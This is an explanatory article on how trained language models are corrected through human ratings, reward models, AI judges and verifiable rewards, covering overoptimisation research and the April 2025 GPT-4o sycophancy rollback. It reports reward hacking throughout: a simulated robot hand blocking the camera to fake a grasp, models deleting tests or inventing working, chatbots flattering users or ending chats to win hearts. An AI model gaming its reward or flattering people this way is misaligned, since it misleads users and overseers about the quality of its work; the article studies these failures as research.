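# Human feedback and automated optimisation as ways of correcting trained AI models

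## How a trained model is corrected, and where people stand in the process

Correcting a trained AI model means changing how it behaves after its main training. A judge rates the model's outputs, and a training program then adjusts the model to make higher-rated outputs more likely. The judge may be a paid worker, a user, a second AI model or a short script that checks answers against a key. AI companies use all of these, usually in combination, and the choice of judge affects what goes wrong and how hard it is to fix.

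Most of the models discussed here are language models. A language model assigns probabilities to text, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject. Given the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It produces a whole answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

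A trained model has billions of weights, too many to correct by hand, so correction works through a loop. The model produces an output and a judge assesses it. The assessment becomes either a number, such as a score of 0.7, or an example of what the output should have looked like. A training program then works out which small change to each weight would make good outputs more likely, applies the changes, and starts again. Any judgement used in this loop is called a correction signal. It is called human feedback when it comes from people, as labels, comparisons, ratings, edits or written comments.

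### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. It may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

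The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work started from, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly written by people, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other AI models.

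Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called the reward, rather than an example answer. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, receives more reward when it does the right thing, and over many episodes learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire answer, which usually receives a single reward. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and it can exceed twenty turns in tasks where the model runs commands and reads the results. Training makes the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more likely and those in badly rewarded ones less likely.

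In practice, training by imitation requires somebody to write a good answer, while training by reward only requires somebody to recognise one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why feedback on answers works so well, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models.

The two methods also change a model differently. Supervised fine-tuning learns from a fixed set of texts, while reinforcement learning learns from what the model currently writes. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained models on compass directions and then tested them on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent, wiping out a skill the model already had. The experiment altered only one rule in one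 task, so the size of the gap should not be taken as typical, but it shows that correcting a model by imitation can damage its performance well outside the training examples.

### The objective and its penalty

The usual goal of reinforcement learning on a language model looks like this:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π generates. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each answer from π under π, by its probability under π₀, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so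 a larger β penalises moving away from π₀ more heavily.

The formula has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal corrected model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with reward. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one earns one point more, the corrected model picks the better-rewarded answer 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, almost always at β = 0.1, and only slightly more than half the time at β = 10. If the reference model makes a bizarre answer a million times less likely than an ordinary one, the bizarre answer needs a reward about 14 points higher to become equally likely at β = 1, but only 1.4 points higher at β = 0.1.

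The main purpose of the penalty is to keep out bizarre answers. A learned judge is trained on a limited range of text, and its scores outside that range are close to guesswork, so some odd outputs will score very well by accident. Hard optimisation finds these outputs, but the penalty subtracts heavily from their scores. It does much less against an ordinary bias in the judge. If the judge scores flattery highly and the reference model already gives flattering replies a reasonable probability, moving towards flattery incurs only a small penalty.

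The penalty is less common than it was. The first team to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the drift and used a controller to adjust β, by at most 2 per cent a step, to stay near it. Later teams generally kept β at a small constant. Lambert reports that by 2026 the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had dropped the penalty. Lambert's own team, training agents to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. Part of the reason is that these runs rely on programs that check answers, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned judges.

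### Who judges, and how the judgement reaches the weights

Ways of correcting a trained model differ in who judges the output and in how that judgement changes the weights, whether by imitation, reward or some other method. These two choices vary independently, but discussions of "human feedback" versus "automation" tend to conflate them.

A program can produce data in the same form as a human labeller. Lambert describes asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish twice, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without. The poem written under the instruction becomes the preferred answer and the other becomes the rejected one, without a person comparing them. The same judgements can also be used to train a model in different ways. Direct preference optimisation trains a model directly on pairs like these, with no separate scoring model. Near the end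 of R1's reinforcement learning, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled answers from the model, judged which ones to keep, and used about 800,000 as examples to imitate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and their comparisons train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output the judge would prefer. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and it then scored answers during reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. People supplied the standard, while software generated the answers, scored them and updated the weights. RLHF therefore combines human feedback with automated optimisation, and it differs from "fully automated" training only in degree.

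### From a person at every step to a program

At one end of the range, a person corrects every output. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call direct human reward for each action "usually impractical" because it takes too much effort, training has to wait for the person, and people are bad at giving consistent numbers. They list many less demanding ways for people to convey what they want, including critiques, comparisons, improved versions of an output and remarks in plain language.

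With a reward model, training does not have to wait for people to judge each output. People judge a sample in advance, and the model uses those judgements to score outputs they never saw. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as central to the method that people are in the loop but need not be present continuously. Collecting the judgements is still expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for comparison data at about $500,000, and expects teams to throw out a good part of the early batches.

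In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human labeller, and people typically write the rules that the judge applies. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a two-phase version called Constitutional AI. The model first learned to critique and revise its own responses using a written list of principles. It then went through reinforcement learning in which an AI, guided by the same principles, chose the more harmless output. According to *Training Pipeline*, a set of teaching slides from Calvin University, people write the principles once and label no individual responses. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasons. The company says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses.

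A closely related method uses a rubric, which breaks the quality of an answer into separate written criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and software combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with a single right answer, but one that depends heavily on how good the judge is.

In the most automated methods, a program computes the reward, for example by running a test suite on the model's code or comparing a result with the known solution. This is called a verifiable reward. The task, its tools, its setting and the scoring code together make up a training environment. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) distinguishes the methods by what they teach: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using scores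 from a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgement using scores from a program.

Most companies combine methods from different points on this range. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then finished training it with a mixture of verifiable rewards and reward models for general preferences.

### Every judge leaves a gap

All of these judges stand in for what the developers want, which nobody can measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between the two as the true value of an output minus the reward it receives. Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the paper's formal account, it occurs when training keeps shifting the model towards outputs that score well while their true value falls.

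The kinds of flaws that training rewards depend on the judge. Reward models built on human comparisons tend to give too much credit for whatever reliably pleased the labellers, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. An AI judge passes its own blind spots on to the model being trained. A program scores only what it checks, so a correct guess with invented working can get the same reward as a sound derivation, and a model rewarded for passing tests may delete the tests.

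Wang and colleagues conclude that the source of the reward is not the core problem, because every source reduces a complex aim to a simple score. This seems to conflict with Lambert's view that verifiable rewards hold up much better under optimisation pressure. Both can be right, because every source of reward has gaps, but those in a test suite are easier to fix than those in a model of human taste. Engineers can read the scoring code and patch it, whereas a reward model's preferences are spread across its weights.

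### What people still do

People in these pipelines judge outputs, write the rules, tasks and examples, and inspect the results. Automation has reduced the judging much more than the writing or inspecting.

Current systems use people for all three roles of writing, judging and inspection. In the July 2026 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection is judging, and the other two are mostly inspection. For writing, OpenAI had experienced professionals create data representing real knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's users may also contribute, since the company may train on their conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex unless they opt out.

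People still check a model's behaviour even when they no longer judge its answers. In 2024 Anthropic gave Claude a character by having it generate messages, answer them in line with a list of traits and rank its own answers, with no human feedback. But the programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted the company's statement that constructing and adjusting the traits was "relatively hands-on", and researchers had to check how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

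### Diagnosis and repair

Inspection matters because training can go wrong. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell and Carlsmith concede that any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and argue that people must be able to find and correct these before they spread.

Finding unwanted behaviour in a trained model involves noticing it and then diagnosing it, which means establishing which signal, data or task taught it to the model. Diagnosis is getting harder as training recipes grow. The developers of Kimi K3 trained nine specialist models and merged their skills into a final one, so a strange habit in the released model could have started in any of the nine or in the merging.

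Repairing a model means changing it to remove an unwanted behaviour. Developers can roll back to an earlier version, relabel data, use a new reward or run another round of training, and they can make repairs at any stage. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

Such episodes differ in whether a user, an employee or a monitoring program detected the behaviour, and in how the investigators found the cause. Some investigators confirm the cause by removing the suspect signal, while others only infer it from the timing. Episodes also differ in what the investigators changed and what remained afterwards. A rollback can remove a behaviour within hours but leave the signal that caused it in the pipeline, where it can produce the same behaviour in the next model.

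## Paid labellers comparing answers

When developers want helpful answers but have no program that can check for them, they usually pay people to compare answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI then used it to build InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the labelling worked.

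### From guidelines to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. OpenAI then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

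Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. A labeller read a prompt, tried to work out what the customer wanted, and ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict, for example when a customer asked for something potentially harmful. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

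Software splits each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10 instead, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could also pass the quality checks by always giving one of those.

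The comparisons train the reward model, which in InstructGPT's case was a language model altered to output a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are their rewards. The function σ turns any difference between the rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win.

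Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.6. The difference is 1.4 and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that about four in five labellers will prefer A. Training penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks A, the penalty is 0.22 and training widens the gap between the rewards slightly. If the labeller picks B, the penalty is 1.62 and training narrows the gap, pushing about four times as hard. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. OpenAI fixed the zero point by setting the average reward of the labellers' own example answers to zero.

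The formula assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If A beats B four times in five, and B beats C four times in five, then A must beat C 16 times in 17, but labellers may not be that consistent. The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in quality between two answers grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeller picks at random, so the predicted probability that the better answer wins never exceeds 95 per cent.

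Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score highly on the reward model, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Collecting comparisons has since become an industry. Lambert describes a typical contract, in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers want comparisons of answers from their own current models, because different models write differently and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer the labeller preferred before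 training the reward model.

### How much one comparison tells

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues compare this with an earlier project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the disagreement does not simply reflect carelessness by hired workers.

A simple calculation turns agreement into accuracy. Assume that every comparison has one right answer, that each labeller finds it with the same probability p, and that labellers make their errors independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

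p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so each labeller is right about 84 per cent of the time. A perfectly reliable choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. A choice that is right with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the remaining uncertainty. Here H(p) is about 0.64, so a comparison carries about 0.36 bits.

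On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three labellers would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The reward model does about as well as one labeller. It predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, close to the rate at which they agreed with each other. Rankings for 33,000 prompts would also hold little information, between 9 and 53 kilobytes depending on how many answers the labellers ranked each time. This can be enough because the reward model starts out as a trained language model and only has to learn which of the many differences it can already detect matter to the labellers.

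These figures depend on the assumptions, which fail in several ways. Many comparisons have no single right answer, because the answers are equally good or labellers have different tastes. If labellers all agreed on 45 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest for these reasons, the agreement rate would still be about 73 per cent, but it would make no sense to call anyone "84 per cent accurate". Comparisons from one ranking are also linked, since a labeller who misreads one of nine answers can get up to eight comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that treating such comparisons as separate examples made the reward model overfit, or memorise its examples, in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all comparisons from a prompt together.

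The most serious problem is that labellers can share an error. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The resulting model copied 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers suspected that labellers were also using it as a shortcut, because they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source. A shared shortcut raises agreement between labellers, so measuring their agreement cannot reveal it. Comparing the labellers with somebody who judges more carefully can reveal it, and so can auditing the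 preference data. When the researchers compared their own choices among four options with the labellers' choices, they agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time but with the labellers only around 40 per cent.

### The robot hand and the reversed reward

Training can also go wrong when the labellers judge correctly. The best-known early example is in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues. People compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the clip in which it came closer to doing so. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp even though it had not taken hold of anything.

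The evaluators did what they were asked to do, but they misjudged the scene because a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around a ball on a flat screen. Hiring more evaluators would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same picture and made the same mistake, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the evaluators or the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

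In the second case, the error came after the labellers had made their judgements. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. They told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A bug introduced during a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever the labellers would rate worst.

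A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to notice and fairly harmless. This bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model kept writing natural English while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. It soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

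Good labelling made the outcome worse, because the more clearly labellers judged what was unacceptable, the more precisely the reversed reward steered the model towards it. Checks on labeller quality would have found nothing wrong, but comparing a few outputs with their final rewards could have caught the bug before training began. The researchers suggested something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. Labellers could recognise the bad text and rate it, but they had no way to stop the run.

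### When the score rises and quality falls

Even with honest labels and correct code, a reward model only approximates its labellers' judgements. If training maximises the reward model's score too aggressively, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Christiano and colleagues saw an early version in the video game Pong. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

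Measuring the effect takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as correct. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxy and gold models.

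They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no change to the weights. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a slightly different curve in each case:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, measured as the improvement over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. α describes how fast R rises at first, and β describes how much further optimisation reduces those gains. The weight of the drift penalty is usually also written β, but it is a different quantity. Both α and β depend on the proxy and the method. R peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

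For a small example with made-up constants, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose that the proxy's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Proxy's score | True quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better quality than choosing from six, although the proxy's score is three times as high. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would have no reason to stop at 150 answers.

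Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is noise. If the proxy's score were true quality plus random error, choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing those whose scores were raised by error. If quality and error varied equally, only half of the apparent gain would be real. But this simple kind of noise would never make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where extra length helps.

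The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, and did not improve quality at a given distance from that point. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

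Collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes should help, since the reward model is then trained on the model's current answers. In their analysis, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final quality. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The analysis assumes, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round.

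*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which do not use a reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Removing the reward model therefore does not remove the problem, which comes from drawing broad conclusions from limited comparisons.

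In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting model that developers allow. While log M is the smaller of the two, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by only about 41 per cent, because it only doubles log M. A tenfold increase in comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

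Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, and the formula fitted well. It still fitted when they added enough random noise to flip about a third of the labels, twice the error rate calculated above for InstructGPT's labellers. These flips were independent, however, so the result doesn't show whether the formula holds when labellers share errors. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

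Making a reward model more accurate on a fixed test does not always make it better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared AI judges of creative writing that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained by the direct judges reached higher peak quality, as measured by a larger reference judge.

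Training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy on the fixed stories from 60 to 83 per cent, but the writing model that learned from it climbed to 803 Elo points under the reference judge and then fell to 501. A model trained for just as long with the untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the reasoning and non-reasoning judges also learned by different methods, and a follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Even so, the results are a good reason to choose a reward model by how well the models trained with it perform, and to save versions of those models during training, since the best one may not be the last.

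Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work on two partial remedies. Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, since the scores are likely to differ for unfamiliar answers. They can also give an answer a score near the low end of the plausible range when the right score is uncertain. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

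### Are some limits fundamental?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue that better labelling and reward models can solve only some of these problems. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class the robot hand problem as tractable because the evaluators lacked information that somebody could supply.

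Several of the fundamental problems that Casper and colleagues describe concern the labellers. People cannot reliably evaluate work that is too hard for them, even with plenty of time. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Persuasive answers can also mislead people, and training then rewards the model for being persuasive.

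Comparisons also don't record how strongly evaluators prefer one answer to another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlook its merits in the rest and value it at 0. They therefore choose A 60 per cent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's, even though the evaluators value B at 4 on average. Similarly, when people hold different views, a single reward follows the majority and treats a minority's strong preference as noise.

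This argument depends partly on what counts as RLHF. If a fix counts as a new method, the limitation remains "fundamental" by definition even though developers no longer face it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp and that many of the problems affect machine learning in general. They conclude that developers should use RLHF alongside other safety measures that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

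Strength of preference is lost partly by choice, since labellers often record it and developers then discard it. Developers could use it if they accepted some of the inconsistency that Ziegler and colleagues found in ratings. The curves of Gao and colleagues suggest that an imperfect reward model can still be useful if developers stop optimising in time, before overoptimisation sets in. Neither their experiments nor those of Aouad and colleagues address the problem of hard tasks, because the labels in them are correct by definition or wrong only at random. More labels will not help if labellers consistently miss the same errors, but asking a different question might. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of several flawed ones.

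Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. They did find that the preferences carried over to other labellers. When they trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent. But all five groups had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. It is also weak evidence about the customers who wrote the prompts. Labellers had to guess from the text of each request what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues accepted that the labellers could guess wrong.

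## Users as judges: ChatGPT's ratings and Cursor's coding assistant

Users know better than hired labellers what they wanted from an answer, because they wrote the request. They also judge answers for free and in far greater numbers than any company could hire. But nobody tests them or gives them instructions, they usually see only one answer, and most of them never rate it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. The company behind the code editor Cursor relied mainly on what programmers did next, such as keeping or discarding the code its models wrote.

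### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers usually tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into one model. Reinforcement learning rewarded several qualities at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and the weight on each reward affected the result.

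The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of its users. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what the primary reward measured.

A made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.5 points less than a frank one, while the thumbs reward gives it 0.8 points more. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall lead is:

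0.8w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.3w − 0.5

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, the ideal trained model flatters less than 1 per cent of the time at w = 0, 8 per cent at w = 0.2 and 82 per cent at w = 0.5. The primary reward still scores flattery just as low, but it no longer determines which answer is more likely. Most of the shift happens over a narrow range of weights, so several changes that each look harmless could together make the model flatter most of the time.

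Lambert suggests in his newsletter, Interconnects, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Hired labellers also reward some flattery when they compare answers, but a labeller has less reason to enjoy praise for a business plan than the plan's author does.

### Why the tests missed it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highly for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

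OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

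OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy, for which its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied test users against the subjective impressions of a few experts. It chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured usage, thumbs ratings and preferences between answers, and the new training reward also came from thumbs ratings. If users rate flattery too generously, training makes the model more flattering and the test then counts this as an improvement. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used a separate gold model to detect when true quality had started to fall. For HH, the closest equivalent was the judgement of the expert testers, who knew OpenAI's written standards for how the model should behave.

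### The rollback and what remained

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it didn't require changing the model's weights. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts. The new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" and omitted the earlier one to match the user's "vibe". The company later confirmed that the omitted instruction had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The full rollback began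 on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. But GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was the default for only a few days, so most of these people were probably talking to other versions. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less flattering default until it released GPT-5 in August.

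The diagnosis is also less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that the changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

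GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the new reward, so the new reward cannot be the whole explanation. User approval may still have influenced GG in some other way. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the April update and would revise its methods to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

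OpenAI also promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block future releases, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had said little about this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

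### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a controlled experiment of the kind missing from the GPT-4o case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions. Training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with the same weights for all three versions.

Users put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages. The researchers built a training set of a million messages, 10 per cent of which had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

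| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Use of the word "bye" rose because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

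The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots, none trained directly on hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. Training on it also produced more hearts, as intended. But hearts measured warmth much better than usefulness, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, problems that predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed.

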